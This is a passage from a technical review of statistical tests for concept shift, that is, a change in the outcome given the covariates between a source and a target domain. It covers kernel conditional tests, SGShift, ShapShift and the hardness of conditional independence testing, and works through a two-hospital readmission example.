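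The test does not separate a change in the relationship from a change in the mix of cases. Among the over-65s in the earlier sections, the return rate for patients with an emergency visit is 40% at both hospitals, but these patients make up 50% of the source group and 80% of the target group. Patients who had a visit and returned are therefore 20% of the source and 32% of the target. In samples of equal size, 62% of them come from the target, compared with 50% of all patients, so with enough data the test reports a difference. To detect a change in the relationship, the test should instead compare that 62% with the target's share of all patients who had a visit, which is also 62%. The shuffling would have to change too, because it treats all patients as equally likely to come from either hospital.

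Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, compare the outcomes given the covariates directly. At each x they define the conditional energy distance, whose square is

2 E|Y_P − Y_Q| − E|Y_P − Y_P′| − E|Y_Q − Y_Q′|

Y_P and Y_P′ are independent draws from the source outcomes at covariates x, and Y_Q and Y_Q′ are independent draws from the target outcomes at x. The distance is zero exactly when the two outcome distributions at x are the same. For a yes/no outcome the formula simplifies to 2D(x)², which is 0.045 inside the region of the two-hospital example and zero elsewhere. The distance also detects the change in spread from the first section, where the means agree everywhere but the squared distance is 1/12 at every x.

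The squared distance between the domains at x is estimated from the outcomes of cases within a bandwidth of x. For a global test, Yan and Zhang add up the squared distances over all x, weighting each by the square of the product of the two densities. This simplifies the calculation, but a covariate value that is ten times rarer in both domains gets a weight 10,000 times smaller, so rare cases barely affect the global statistic. Smoothing also biases the statistic, and with four or more covariates the bias does not become negligible as the samples grow. The number of calculations rises with the fourth power of the sample size, so doubling the data makes the test take 16 times as long.

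A later version by Yan, Li and Zhang also covers local tests. Its guarantees hold only in the limit of infinitely many cases, a serious limitation for a local test because few cases lie near any one covariate value.

### The rejection region and its two kinds of error

*A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) defines the covariate rejection region as the set of covariate values where the test rejects "no difference". A perfect test would reject at every x where the relationship differs and at no others. The paper aims for guarantees that hold for finite samples and for the region as a whole.

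The type I error region contains the covariate values where the test rejects although the relationship did not change, and the type II error region contains the values where the relationship changed but the test does not reject. In the two-hospital example, the relationship changed for patients over 65 with two or more earlier admissions. If the test rejects for patients over 70 with at least one earlier admission, the type I error region is patients over 70 with exactly one earlier admission, and the type II error region is patients aged 66 to 70 with two or more.

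A test's error guarantee can hold at each x separately, as in the 1936 technique, or over all x together, as in Potthoff's version. Massiani and colleagues aim for the joint guarantee, under which the chance of falsely rejecting at even one x is at most, say, 5%. This is stronger than controlling the false discovery rate.

No comparable guarantee is possible for missed changes. The data cannot show a change outside the common support, so the test should not reject there. Any power at such values must come from an assumption that connects them to values with data. Lee and colleagues' proof that a test valid for every pair of distributions has no power raises the same difficulty. Massiani and colleagues deal with it by specifying in advance a class of possible relationships, called the prior set, and proving the guarantee for every relationship in it.

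### From confidence bounds to a threshold at each value

Their general recipe is simple. Fit one model per domain, f_P and f_Q, using a method that comes with confidence bounds B_P(x) and B_Q(x). With high probability, each model's error has to stay within its bound at every x. The test rejects at x if

|f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| > B_P(x) + B_Q(x)

which means that the two confidence intervals at x do not overlap. Suppose the fitted readmission rates are 20% at the source and 35% at the target. With bounds of four and six points, the gap of 15 is larger than 10 and the test rejects. With bounds of nine points each, it does not.

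If the true average outcome at x is the same in both domains and both bounds hold, f_P(x) and f_Q(x) each lie within their bound of that average, so the gap between them cannot exceed the sum of the bounds. The test can therefore make a type I error only if at least one bound fails. If each fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of any type I error is at most 5%.

Requiring the intervals not to overlap is stricter than necessary. At a single x with equally precise normal estimates, the estimates must differ by about 3.2 standard errors of the difference, whereas an ordinary test requires 1.96. An analyst can also add the tolerance to the right-hand side, so that the rejection region contains only values where the difference exceeds the tolerance.

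Massiani and colleagues apply the recipe to kernel ridge regression. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two covariate values are. The Gaussian kernel is 1 when the values are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The regression chooses the function f that minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ‖f‖². The norm ‖f‖ is larger for functions that take large values or change sharply, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

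The bound for this method is B(x) = β × σ(x), with

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹k(X, x)

K is the matrix of similarities between all pairs of cases, and k(x, X) lists the similarities between x and each case. σ(x) does not depend on the outcomes. It is small where many cases lie near x and close to 1 where none do. Suppose the data consist of 99 patients with the same covariates, and λ = 1. Then σ is 0.1 at that covariate value, 0.87 at a value with similarity 0.5 to it, and almost 1 far away.

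For an ordinary numerical outcome, the multiplier is

β = S + (r/√λ) × √(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ) / δ))

S is an upper bound on the norm of the true function, r is a bound on the size of the noise, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The first term covers the error from the penalty, which pulls the fitted function towards zero, and the second covers the error from the noise.

For the 99 identical patients and a yes/no outcome, r can be 0.5. With S = 0.5 and δ = 0.025, β is 2.23 and the bound is 22 percentage points in either direction. An ordinary 97.5% interval for a readmission rate of 20% would extend about nine points in either direction. To distinguish readmission rates of 20% and 35%, each hospital would need about 1,000 patients with these covariates.

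The bounds are automatically wide where either domain has little data, so the test will rarely reject outside the common support, where the 1936 technique is most likely to report a difference.

### One bound for all values, and data that depend on each other

The model's error at x is at most σ(x), which does not involve the noise, times a factor that is the same for every x. That factor combines the limit S with a single number computed from the noise. If that number is small enough, the bound holds at all covariate values, including any the analyst picks after looking at the results. Potthoff's version works the same way, with an intercept and a slope in place of a whole function.

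The bound requires only that, given everything observed so far, the next outcome follows the relationship at its own covariates, so the cases need not be independent. The guarantee would still hold if a hospital used earlier outcomes to choose which patients to follow up next. It would not hold for an infection that spreads from one patient to the next, because a patient's outcome would then depend on earlier outcomes as well as on the covariates.

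The proof uses the same kind of running number as Zhou and colleagues' betting procedure for audits, so the bound is valid at every sample size at once and an analyst can repeat the test as data arrive. For independent cases, Massiani and colleagues also prove a bound that holds at one fixed sample size but requires fewer assumptions about the kernel.

The test compares means, but the analyst can compare other features of the distribution by transforming the outcome first. If the regression predicts both Y and Y², a difference in spread shows up as a difference in the mean of Y². Applying a Gaussian kernel to the outcomes extends the comparison to the whole distribution, and most of the paper's new mathematics is for making the bounds work in that case. A later version, *Kernel Conditional Tests From Learning-Theoretic Bounds*, presents the method as a general way to test features of a conditional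 distribution.

In one simulation, the two noise distributions had the same mean but different shapes. The version with the Gaussian kernel, which compares whole distributions, detected the difference, while a linear version, which compares only means, rejected no more often than chance. But when only the means differed, the Gaussian versions missed the change more often than the linear one.

### Setting the threshold by resampling

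An analyst rarely knows S or r, and the theoretical thresholds are very cautious even for someone who does. Massiani and colleagues gave the test the true noise variance in a simulation and still found that its error rates hardly responded to the chosen significance level. They therefore recommend a bootstrap, which estimates β from the data. For each domain, the procedure is:

1. Draw two new datasets from the domain's own cases, at random with replacement, each as large as the original.
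2. Fit a model to each and find the smallest β at which the test would not reject anywhere on a grid of covariate values.
3. Repeat many times and take a high quantile of these values, such as the 97.5th percentile.

Both new datasets come from the same domain, so any difference between their fits is noise. The resulting thresholds were much tighter than the theoretical ones, and the test missed fewer real differences. But with small datasets, the bootstrap rejected too often.

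### Differences in rarely sampled areas

In the most relevant experiment, Massiani and colleagues studied a change that affects few cases. They used two covariates, each between −3 and 3, and drew a smooth random function as the relationship in one sample. For the other sample, they added a bump of height 1 to this function at the centre. They then varied the share of cases in the area of the bump and compared their test with Hu and Lei's rank test.

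When that share was low, the local test detected the difference more often, even though the rank test used the true densities instead of estimates. The reason is the same as in the two-hospital example, where 900 unaffected patients at each hospital diluted the evidence from the 100 in the region. A local test compares the gap inside the area with the uncertainty there, so cases outside the area don't dilute the evidence.

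The bump was at least as large as anything in the original relationship, though, because the common function could not exceed 1 in absolute value. A 15-point rise in a readmission rate, measured on noisy yes/no outcomes, is much harder to detect. If 5% of 100 cases fall in the area, the test has about five outcomes there, which is too few for any method to establish such a rise.

When the difference was not confined to an area where cases are rare, the two tests made errors at similar rates on samples of 100 cases. This counts in the kernel test's favour, because only the rank test used the true noise distribution. Massiani and colleagues say they did not set out to show that their method beats others.

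They also simulated a system whose next state depends on its current one, and changed that relationship partway through. The test compared 2,000 reference observations with a moving window of the latest 50, and detected the change before the window had filled with observations made after it. In higher dimensions, the change had to be larger for the test to detect it. One likely reason is that the new relationship moved the system into states that the reference data did not cover. Something similar could happen at a hospital if a new discharge policy changed both the readmission rates and the kinds of patients who came back.

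### What the guarantee rests on

The 5% guarantee holds only if the true relationship belongs to the prior set S. The analyst cannot confirm this from the data, because the relationship may change sharply between two observed cases, and so has to choose S from outside knowledge. S must be large enough to contain the true relationship, but if it is too large the test almost never rejects.

In the two-hospital example, the target's readmission rate jumps from 20% to 35% at age 65 among patients with two or more earlier admissions. A function that jumps is outside the class for a Gaussian kernel, so the assumption fails. If the data record age in whole years, the function is in the class but may need a very large S. The regression smooths the jump and assigns part of the rise to patients aged 63 and 64, so with a small S the test could report a change for them. Rules such as Medicare eligibility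 at 65 create jumps like this in real data.

The published experiments do not cover this weakness. In each of them, the true relationship came from the class of functions that the test assumed, so the method's main assumption was true.

The bootstrap has no proof behind it, and it mostly misses the error caused by the regularisation penalty. Its two resampled datasets have the same mix of covariates, so the penalty distorts both fits in much the same way and the distortion mostly cancels. Two real hospitals have different mixes and often very different sample sizes, so the distortions differ. This happened in the second section's example of a regularised model, where neither of the two apparent 7.5-point changes was real. The theoretical bound covers such errors through S, but the bootstrap mostly measures noise. Before using the bootstrap on two domains of unequal size, it is best to try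 it on simulated data with the same covariates and no change in the relationship.

With many covariates, cases become dissimilar to each other, so σ(x) is close to 1 nearly everywhere and the test rejects almost nowhere. The rejection region also becomes hard to interpret. With one covariate it is a pair of cut-offs, such as 55.6 and 63.1, but with many it is the solution of an inequality between two fitted functions. Kim and colleagues had to reduce their seven galaxy measurements to a two-dimensional map to display their result. A doctor can still look up the result for one patient, but a manager deciding which patients to follow up needs a readable rule.

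A decision tree can approximate the rejection region, as in Algorithm 1. Because the guarantee covers all covariate values together, it also holds for any rule that lies entirely inside the region, however many rules the analyst tried before choosing one. SHIFT's p-value does not carry over to its readable rule in this way. But a leaf that extends beyond the region includes patients for whom the test established no difference, and Massiani and colleagues checked for rejections only at covariate values in their data. To apply the guarantee to a rule, the analyst would have to check every combination of covariates that the rule allows, which is easy for age and number of admissions but not for 50 covariates.

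## Naming the variables involved instead of a region

With 50 covariates, almost any description of a region is hard to read, so a short list of the variables involved in the change may be more useful. *Feature-Interpretable Real Concept Drift Detection* argues that knowing these variables helps the owner of a model decide when to retrain it, and is also valuable in itself, for example to a company that manages its stock by understanding how demand has changed.

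SHIFT's variable-level tests also return sets of variables, but only to explain a loss of accuracy. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) start with the variables. Their method, SGShift, looks for a small set A of covariates such that the difference between the two domains depends only on A. They look for a small set because they expect real changes to involve few variables.

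For a yes/no outcome, SGShift measures the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of probabilities. Write m_P(x) and m_Q(x) for the probability of the outcome in the source and the target. The model is

logit m_Q(x) = logit m_P(x) + δ₁φ₁(x) + … + δ_Kφ_K(x)

The analyst chooses the functions φ in advance. One might be age, and another might equal 1 for patients with two or more earlier admissions and 0 for the rest. The list includes only the functions with a nonzero δ.

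Which variables are involved depends on the scale used to measure the change. A rise of 0.77 in the log-odds takes a readmission risk from 20% to 35%, but a risk of 2% only to 4.2%. Even if one variable accounts for the whole change in log-odds, D(x) still depends on every covariate that affects the source risk.

### Fitting only the change

SGShift starts from a model of any kind trained on the source. It keeps this model fixed and uses the target's cases only to estimate the δ's. The estimates minimise the prediction error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the δ's. The penalty keeps a δ at exactly zero unless the data support a change strongly enough, and a smaller λ allows more variables to have nonzero δ's.

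In the two-hospital example, suppose the source model is correct, an unpenalised intercept absorbs the average rise of 1.5 points, and every φ has a standard deviation of one. The first variable to enter is then the one whose covariance with the outcome is largest in absolute value. The covariance is 0.030 for the indicator of two or more admissions and 0.023 for the indicator of being over 65. With 1,000 target patients, the covariance of each unrelated variable varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.013, and the largest of 30 such covariances is typically about 0.029, so the true variables would barely stand out.

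Lyu and colleagues argue that a simple update still needs less target data than the alternatives they tested, all of which train a separate target model. Such a model must relearn the whole relationship from the target's few outcomes, and regularising it can produce false changes, as in the second section. SGShift's penalty pulls the change itself towards zero, so with too little data it is more likely to list no variables than to list wrong ones.

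They also prove that, under standard conditions, the squared error of the estimated δ's is at most proportional to a × ln(K)/n, where a is the number of true changes and n is the number of target cases. With two true changes, going from 30 candidates to 60 raises a × ln(K) from 6.8 to 8.2. The error of an ordinary regression would double, because it grows in proportion to the number of coefficients. As they note in the paper's later version, the theorem does not guarantee that the selected variables are the right ones.

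With this approach, an error in the source model can look like a change between domains. If the source model underestimates risk for heart failure patients at both hospitals, the update will correct this in the target data and heart failure will appear on the list, even though its relationship to the outcome is the same at both. A version called SGShift-A therefore adds a second set of coefficients that apply to both domains and have a lighter penalty, so that an error common to both does not count as a change.

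This works only for errors that the chosen functions can describe. If both the source model and the update fit straight lines to a curved relationship with age, SGShift can list age when only the patient mix differs, because it does not reweight the samples as Algorithm 1 does.

### Keeping chance selections off the list

SGShift-K controls false selections with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the covariates. It generates the copies without using the outcome, but they have the same correlations with each other and with the other covariates as the originals do. The analyst fits the update with originals and copies together and computes, for each variable, W = |δ| of the original minus |δ| of its copy, where δ is the fitted coefficient. If a variable is irrelevant, its original and its copy are equally likely to have the larger |δ|, so the analyst can use the number of large negative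 W's to estimate how many large positive ones are due to chance.

To keep the false discovery rate at q, the procedure takes the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of variables with W ≤ −t) / (number of variables with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the variables with W ≥ t. Since the numerator is at least 1, a limit of 10% requires at least ten selected variables, and a limit of 20% requires at least five. If the change involves only age and earlier admissions, the procedure at 10% will usually select nothing. This fits badly with the aim of a short list.

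Knockoffs are random, so Lyu and colleagues repeat the procedure and keep variables that are selected in a large enough share of the runs. They bound the expected number of false selections by assuming that an irrelevant variable is rarely selected in any run. However, all runs use the same patients, so a variable that looks relevant by chance in this sample will tend to score higher than its knockoff repeatedly. In the first version of the paper, they also bounded the false discovery rate of this list. In the later version, they say that the guarantee applies to a different way of combining the runs, due to Ren and Barber.

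The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the source model. A variable may predict the outcome equally well in both domains, while its copy adds nothing. If the source model gets that variable's effect slightly wrong, the original corrects the error better than the copy can, and the procedure wrongly counts the variable as changed.

### How well it found planted changes

Lyu and colleagues tested SGShift on three medical datasets with real covariates and simulated outcomes, so that they knew which variables had changed:

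- Readmission of diabetic patients, with 33 covariates, 49,213 source cases from elective or urgent admissions and 24,402 target cases from emergency admissions.
- Hospitalisation for COVID-19, with 30 covariates, 11,268 source cases from before 2022 and 2,219 target cases from January 2022, early in the Omicron wave.
- Hospital costs of critically ill patients, with 64 covariates, 5,453 source cases who survived and 1,817 target cases who died in hospital.

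They fitted a model to the real source outcomes, generated new outcomes from it, and altered the effect of selected variables in the target. They compared SGShift with three methods that train a separate model in each domain. One regresses the difference between the two models' predictions on the covariates. Another lists the variables that the tree in Algorithm 1 uses. The third ranks variables by how much their Shapley values differ between the two models. A variable's Shapley value is its average contribution to a prediction over all orders of adding the variables. The third method adapts a test from *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) for changes in a model's behaviour when no target outcomes are available.

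Each table cell gives two numbers. The first is the AUC, which here is the chance that a changed variable ranks above an unchanged one. The second is the share of changed variables flagged when 10% of the unchanged ones are also flagged. "Same" means the source model was of the same type as the model that generated the outcomes.

| Data and source model | SGShift | SGShift with knockoffs | Regression on differences | Algorithm 1's tree | Shapley differences |
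|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, same | 0.80 / 0.42 | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.29 | 0.77 / 0.34 |
| Readmission, different | 0.79 / 0.43 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.33 | 0.72 / 0.30 | 0.76 / 0.30 |
| COVID-19, same | 0.86 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.33 | 0.76 / 0.41 | 0.81 / 0.59 |
| COVID-19, different | 0.85 / 0.47 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.77 / 0.46 |
| Costs, same | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.40 | 0.82 / 0.70 |
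| Costs, different | 0.86 / 0.65 | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.38 | 0.76 / 0.51 |

SGShift with knockoffs did best throughout. When the researchers reduced the target sample, it still did best at every size, often with two or three times the recall of the alternatives. But without knockoffs, SGShift had a lower AUC than the Shapley differences in 17 of the 48 combinations of dataset, generating model and source model in the detailed results.

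The comparison favours SGShift in one respect, because the planted changes for the two yes/no outcomes were additive on the log-odds scale, as its model assumes. Algorithm 1 looks for regions where probabilities differ, so its tree may reasonably split on variables that affect the source risk, and these splits counted as errors here. But SGShift still did well when its assumptions were wrong. In a further test on the cost data, where the effect of one variable on the change depended on another, SGShift with knockoffs reached an AUC of 0.92 without interaction terms, against 0.80 for the best alternative.

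The planted changes may also have been easy to find. In an experiment where every variable changed slightly, the planted changes had a size of 3. For a yes/no variable and a yes/no outcome, a change of that size would raise a risk from 20% to 83%.

A good ranking of variables also doesn't guarantee a limit on false selections. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the main experiments with Ren and Barber's procedure, an average of at most 5% of the selected variables were false in the sparse settings. The procedure found 91% of the changed variables in the cost data, 74% in the COVID-19 data and only 21% in the readmission data when the source model was of a different type.

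On the real COVID-19 outcomes, the top variable for every type of model was respiratory failure, whose link to hospitalisation weakened. This agrees with other evidence that Omicron was milder and infected lung cells less easily. Updating a few variables closed much of the gap in prediction error between the source model and one trained on the target, while further variables added little. The paper takes this as evidence that real changes are sparse. That is only partly convincing, because one of several correlated variables can stand in for the others, and updating a few variables can predict well even when many relationships changed.

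### Ranking variables by their effect on the loss

The variable whose coefficient changed most may not be the one that most reduced a model's accuracy. Feng and colleagues simulated an outcome in which one coefficient fell from 2 to 0.8 and another from 0.4 to −0.4. The first changed more, but their method ranked the second as more important for the change in accuracy, probably because the source model still had the right sign for the first coefficient but the wrong sign for the second.

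Their method scores a set of variables by how much of the variation in loss changes the set explains, like the R² of a regression, and then uses Shapley values to divide the credit among the variables. In the two-hospital example, with a model that predicts "will not return" for everyone, a general rise in risk explains 10% of the variation. Age alone explains 33%, admissions alone 50%, and both together 100%. Averaging each variable's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added gives 37% to age and 53% to admissions. The other 10% goes to the general rise.

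Feng and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts public health insurance, trained on 3,000 people in Nebraska. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because of an outcome-conditional shift. Annual income was significantly more important than the other 30 covariates, but the data were insufficient to rank the rest. They suggest that differences in the cost of living may be the reason, but the ranking does not show at which incomes the relationship changed.

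### Explaining a change in predictions

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the similar-sounding question of why a model's average prediction has changed, for example why a bank's model approves more loans than last year. The method attributes the change to shifts in the make-up of the applicants, such as the share of employed people who earn under $50,000.

If the model is a single decision tree, its average prediction depends only on the probability of going each way at each split. Suppose a tree predicts a readmission risk of 5% for patients up to 65. For older patients, it predicts 10% without an emergency visit in the past year and 40% with one. At the source, 30% of patients are over 65, and half of those had a visit. At the target, the shares are 40% and 80%, so the average prediction rises from 11% to 16.6%. Changing the share over 65 adds 2.0 points if it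 is changed first and 2.9 if it is changed last, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.45. Changing the share with a visit adds 2.7 points if it is changed first and 3.6 if it is changed last, so its Shapley value is 3.15. The two values add up to the total increase of 5.6 points.

Bewley and colleagues use conditional probabilities because the analyst can change one without changing the others. Changing the share of patients in a single leaf would force the other shares to adjust so that the total is still one, and the result would depend on how they adjusted.

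For a random forest, the method picks the single tree that best explains the change. For other models, such as neural networks, it grows a separate tree to explain the change. Either tree leaves part of the change unexplained. Over 250 pairs of US states and years in census data, that part averaged below 6% for each type of model. With a separately grown tree, the method may attribute some of the change to a variable that the model does not use but that correlates with one it does.

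ShapShift does not find a change in the outcome given the covariates. A fixed model gives the same prediction for the same covariates in both domains, so its average prediction can change only if the mix of cases changes. In the two-hospital example, the mix is identical, so ShapShift would report no change, although readmissions in the region rose by 15 points. In the tree example, it explains a rise of 5.6 points even if every patient's true risk given the covariates is the same at both hospitals. It needs no outcomes from the target, so it is useful before they arrive.

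Bewley and colleagues note that the method could explain the average of any quantity computed from the data. If an analyst used the recorded outcome instead of the prediction, an outcome-conditional shift would end up in the unexplained part, along with any change in the patient mix within the leaves.

### A corner and a coefficient

Whether a region or a list of variables is the better answer depends on the shape of the change. In the two-hospital example, the relationship changes only for patients over 65 with two or more earlier admissions, so this short region describes the change completely. The list "age, earlier admissions" is just as short, but it does not show the cut-offs or that a patient has to meet both conditions. Only a quarter of patients who meet at least one condition are affected.

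An update with one term for each variable also gets the risks wrong. Without a penalty and with plenty of data, it would give the patients in the corner a risk of 30% instead of 35%. It would give 25% to younger patients with two or more admissions, whose true risk is still 20%. Adding the product of the two indicators fixes this with a single nonzero coefficient, but the analyst has to include it in advance, with the right cut-offs. Thirty variables have 435 pairs, and including them all raises ln(K) from 3.4 to 6.1, which nearly doubles the error bound.

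Suppose a single coefficient changes for everyone. Each earlier admission multiplies the odds of returning by 1.35 at the source and by 1.65 at the target, and nothing else differs. The list has one entry, "earlier admissions", and one number describes the whole change. The table shows the rise in readmission risk, in percentage points, for three kinds of patient.

| Risk with no earlier admissions | 1 admission | 2 admissions | 3 admissions | 5 admissions |
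|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 24.3 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 15.2 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 6.6 |

With a tolerance of five points, the region starts at two admissions for patients in the top row, three in the middle row and five in the bottom row. An exact rule for the region would need a condition for every variable that affects the risk, such as age and each diagnosis. A shallow tree would include some of these conditions, and a reader could easily conclude that the effect of age had changed.

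A manager choosing whom to call after discharge may still need the long answer, because that choice depends on the rise in risk, which is only 1.9 points for a patient in the bottom row with three admissions. Someone looking for the cause would do better with the single variable. Neither answer can include a variable that the hospitals did not record.

An analyst can also use the list of variables to find a region. If the log-odds change only through the listed variables, D(x) depends only on those variables and the source risk. The analyst could then search for regions with a tree that uses earlier admissions and the source model's forecast instead of 50 covariates. The rule would be much shorter, provided that the forecast is accurate and the list is right, but the analyst would still have to test the region on cases not used to choose the list or the region.

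## How much data it takes to find a region

The five approaches need different numbers of cases, and all of them need assumptions about the data. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves that such assumptions are necessary. Suppose the covariates are continuous, and a test keeps its type I error at 5% for every distribution in which the relationship between outcome and covariates is the same in both domains. That test will detect a real change at most 5% of the time, however large the change is and however many cases the analyst collects, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

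Their theorem is about testing whether two variables are independent given a third. They point out that it also covers comparing two conditional distributions, with the domain as one of the variables. Lee and colleagues showed that this step needs its own proof when the number of cases from each domain is fixed, and their proof uses the fact that a random number of cases per domain would stay close to its average. The result holds for any two sample sizes and any significance level, even if every variable stays within known limits.

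### Why no sample is large enough

Suppose the two hospitals in the running example record each patient's age to unlimited decimal places. No two patients have the same age, so the analyst never sees two outcomes at the same covariate value. Among patients over 65 with two or more earlier admissions, 20% return at the source and 35% at the target.

In a second pair of hospitals, patients in this region return 20% of the time if the thirtieth decimal of their age is even and 35% of the time if it is odd, at both hospitals. Nearly all the source's patients have an even digit there, and nearly all the target's have an odd one. The relationship is the same at both hospitals and only the mix of patients differs, so the null hypothesis is true for this pair. But samples from the two pairs look alike unless the analyst checks the thirtieth decimal, so a test that detects the change in the first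 pair will also wrongly reject the null hypothesis in the second.

Checking the thirtieth decimal doesn't help in general, because another null distribution can hide the information in the fortieth. Shah and Peters write the variables in binary, cut them off after many digits, and append the digits of one variable to the end of the covariate. The covariate hardly changes but now contains that variable. For any given test, they can place the hidden digits far enough along that the test almost never gives a different result than it would on the original data.

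The difficulty comes from the number of null distributions. Shah and Peters show that, with enough data, an analyst could distinguish some real changes from any one null distribution known in advance. But the analyst doesn't know which one to rule out, and a mixture of many null distributions can imitate the change almost perfectly.

The theorem applies only to tests that are valid for all null distributions at once. For any one null distribution, a test's type I error may well approach 5% as the sample grows, but at every sample size there are other null distributions for which it is not yet close to 5%. Valid tests with power also exist when the analyst knows the probability of each domain given the covariates. Investigators know this probability in a randomised drug trial because they set it, but an analyst comparing two hospitals would have to estimate it.

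### Grouping cases that are alike

The theorem does not apply when the covariates take only a few values. If the hospitals record age in three bands and earlier admissions as none, one, or two or more, many patients share each combination. Where the relationship has not changed, the outcome does not depend on the hospital among patients with the same combination, so the analyst can shuffle the hospital labels within each combination and recompute the statistic many times. The resulting p-value is valid at any sample size.

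Real records are also discrete, since age is usually recorded in whole years. But with 50 covariates, nearly every combination occurs in only one patient, and shuffling labels among patients with the same combination then changes nothing. The analyst is no better off than with continuous covariates.

The usual approach is to assume that patients with similar covariates have similar outcomes, and to group similar patients into bins. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) derives how much data this takes for one continuous covariate. When the other two variables are discrete, as the domain and a yes/no outcome are, the smallest change that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of cases. A test that bins the covariate achieves this rate. In a simple comparison of two proportions, the smallest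 detectable gap shrinks faster, in proportion to n^(−1/2). Detecting a change half as large therefore takes 4 times as many cases when comparing two proportions, and about 5.7 times as many with the continuous covariate. By the paper's formula, an outcome with 20 categories also needs about three times as many cases as one with two.

Bins fixed in advance tend to be badly balanced, with most patients in a few of them. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, let the analyst choose the bins after seeing the covariates, for example by pairing each patient with a close neighbour. Two neighbours are not identical, so shuffling their labels is only approximately valid. With pairs, the type I error exceeds the chosen level by at most

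4 × sum over pairs (i, j) of |π(x_i) − π(x_j)| × |m(x_i) − m(x_j)|

where π(x) is the probability that a patient with covariates x comes from the target, and m(x) is the probability of readmission, which is the same at both hospitals if nothing changed. The formula multiplies the two differences, so it is enough for one of them to be small. With 1,000 pairs whose members differ by 0.2 percentage points on both, the excess is at most 1.6 points. With a difference of one point on both, the bound is 40 points, which is no use.

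More data brings neighbours closer together. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a single covariate, the average product of differences between neighbours shrinks to zero whatever the distribution, but can do so arbitrarily slowly. So even with one covariate, no sample size is large enough to make this average small for every distribution.

Small bins lose some power. In a linear model with normal noise, Chen and colleagues find that pairs keep about 71% of the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test when the dependence is weak. The same factor applies when comparing the two hospitals. If the analyst forms pairs without looking at the hospital, half of them contain two patients from the same hospital and are useless for the comparison. A sample that would give 80% power in a direct comparison gives about 51% with pairs and 76% with bins of ten. Chen and colleagues conclude that large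 bins add risk for little gain, since they group less similar patients together.

### What averaging over a region gains

SHIFT tests average changes over sizeable subgroups instead of a change at each covariate value, but this alone doesn't avoid the theorem. If the relationship is the same at every covariate value, the average change is zero in every subgroup, so the hospitals with the hidden decimals also satisfy SHIFT's null hypothesis. A test valid for every distribution in that hypothesis would have no power either.

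Averaging does weaken the assumptions needed. Comparing the raw readmission rates of a fixed region requires no smoothness assumption, because it involves only two proportions. Correcting for the patient mix requires models of the outcome and the domain, but only the product of their errors has to be small, as with SHIFT's corrected estimate.

Shah and Peters' own test, the generalised covariance measure, is also an average and has a similar requirement. If the analyst can assume only smoothness, which is roughly the number of derivatives a function has, at least one of the two functions must have a smoothness of at least half the number of covariates. That is one derivative for two covariates, but 25 for 50 covariates, and nobody could check that a function has 25 derivatives. The requirement is much easier to meet if the analyst can assume a simple structure instead, such as the risk being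 a linear function of a few of the 50 covariates.

### Where the false alarms come from in practice

In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) doubt that cases involving far-off decimals explain why popular tests so often fail on ordinary data, such as hospital records. They study kernel tests, which subtract from each of two variables its average given the covariates, then check whether the remainders are related. If the analyst knew the true averages, a simple version of the test would have the right type I error at any sample size and would detect any fixed change with enough data. The whole difficulty with these tests is therefore estimating the averages, which for two hospitals are the readmission risk and the probability that a patient comes from the target hospital.

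Errors in the two models can look like a change in the relationship. Suppose the oldest patients are more common at the target hospital and also more likely to be readmitted, and the models miss both patterns. Both residuals are then positive on average for these patients, so the test finds a link between hospital and readmission that the covariates explain.

In simulations by He and colleagues, the type I error rose well above 5% for some kernel settings when the models were fitted on 200 cases, but stayed under control at every setting with 1,000. In another experiment with several covariates, the test gave false positives 21% of the time when the averages and the kernel used the same covariates, and 10% of the time when they used different ones. Adding test cases without improving the models makes false positives more common, because the noise shrinks while the bias stays, much as with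 Hu and Lei's random forests. An analyst who gets more data should therefore use a good part of it to fit the models.

Choosing the kernel's width is also a problem when the region is small. The width that predicts the outcome best can be far too wide for finding the change. For example, readmission risk may vary slowly with age while the change affects only a narrow age band. He and colleagues suggest choosing the width that gives the most power on a training split. But when the models are poorly fitted, this choice tends to favor widths where the models' errors look most like a change. With little data, tuning the width this way therefore makes the test less trustworthy.

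### Sample sizes for the two hospitals

The running example shows how many cases the comparison itself needs once the models are not a concern. The hospitals have the same patient mix, so the analyst can compare raw rates. The number of cases per domain needed inside the region is

m = (z_level + z_power)² × [p_P(1 − p_P) + p_Q(1 − p_Q)] / (p_Q − p_P)²

where p_P and p_Q are the region's readmission rates at the source and the target. For a two-sided 5% level, z_level is 1.96, and for 80% power, z_power is 0.84. With rates of 20% and 35%,

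m = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.15² ≈ 135

The region holds a tenth of all patients, so each hospital needs about 1,350 patients in all.

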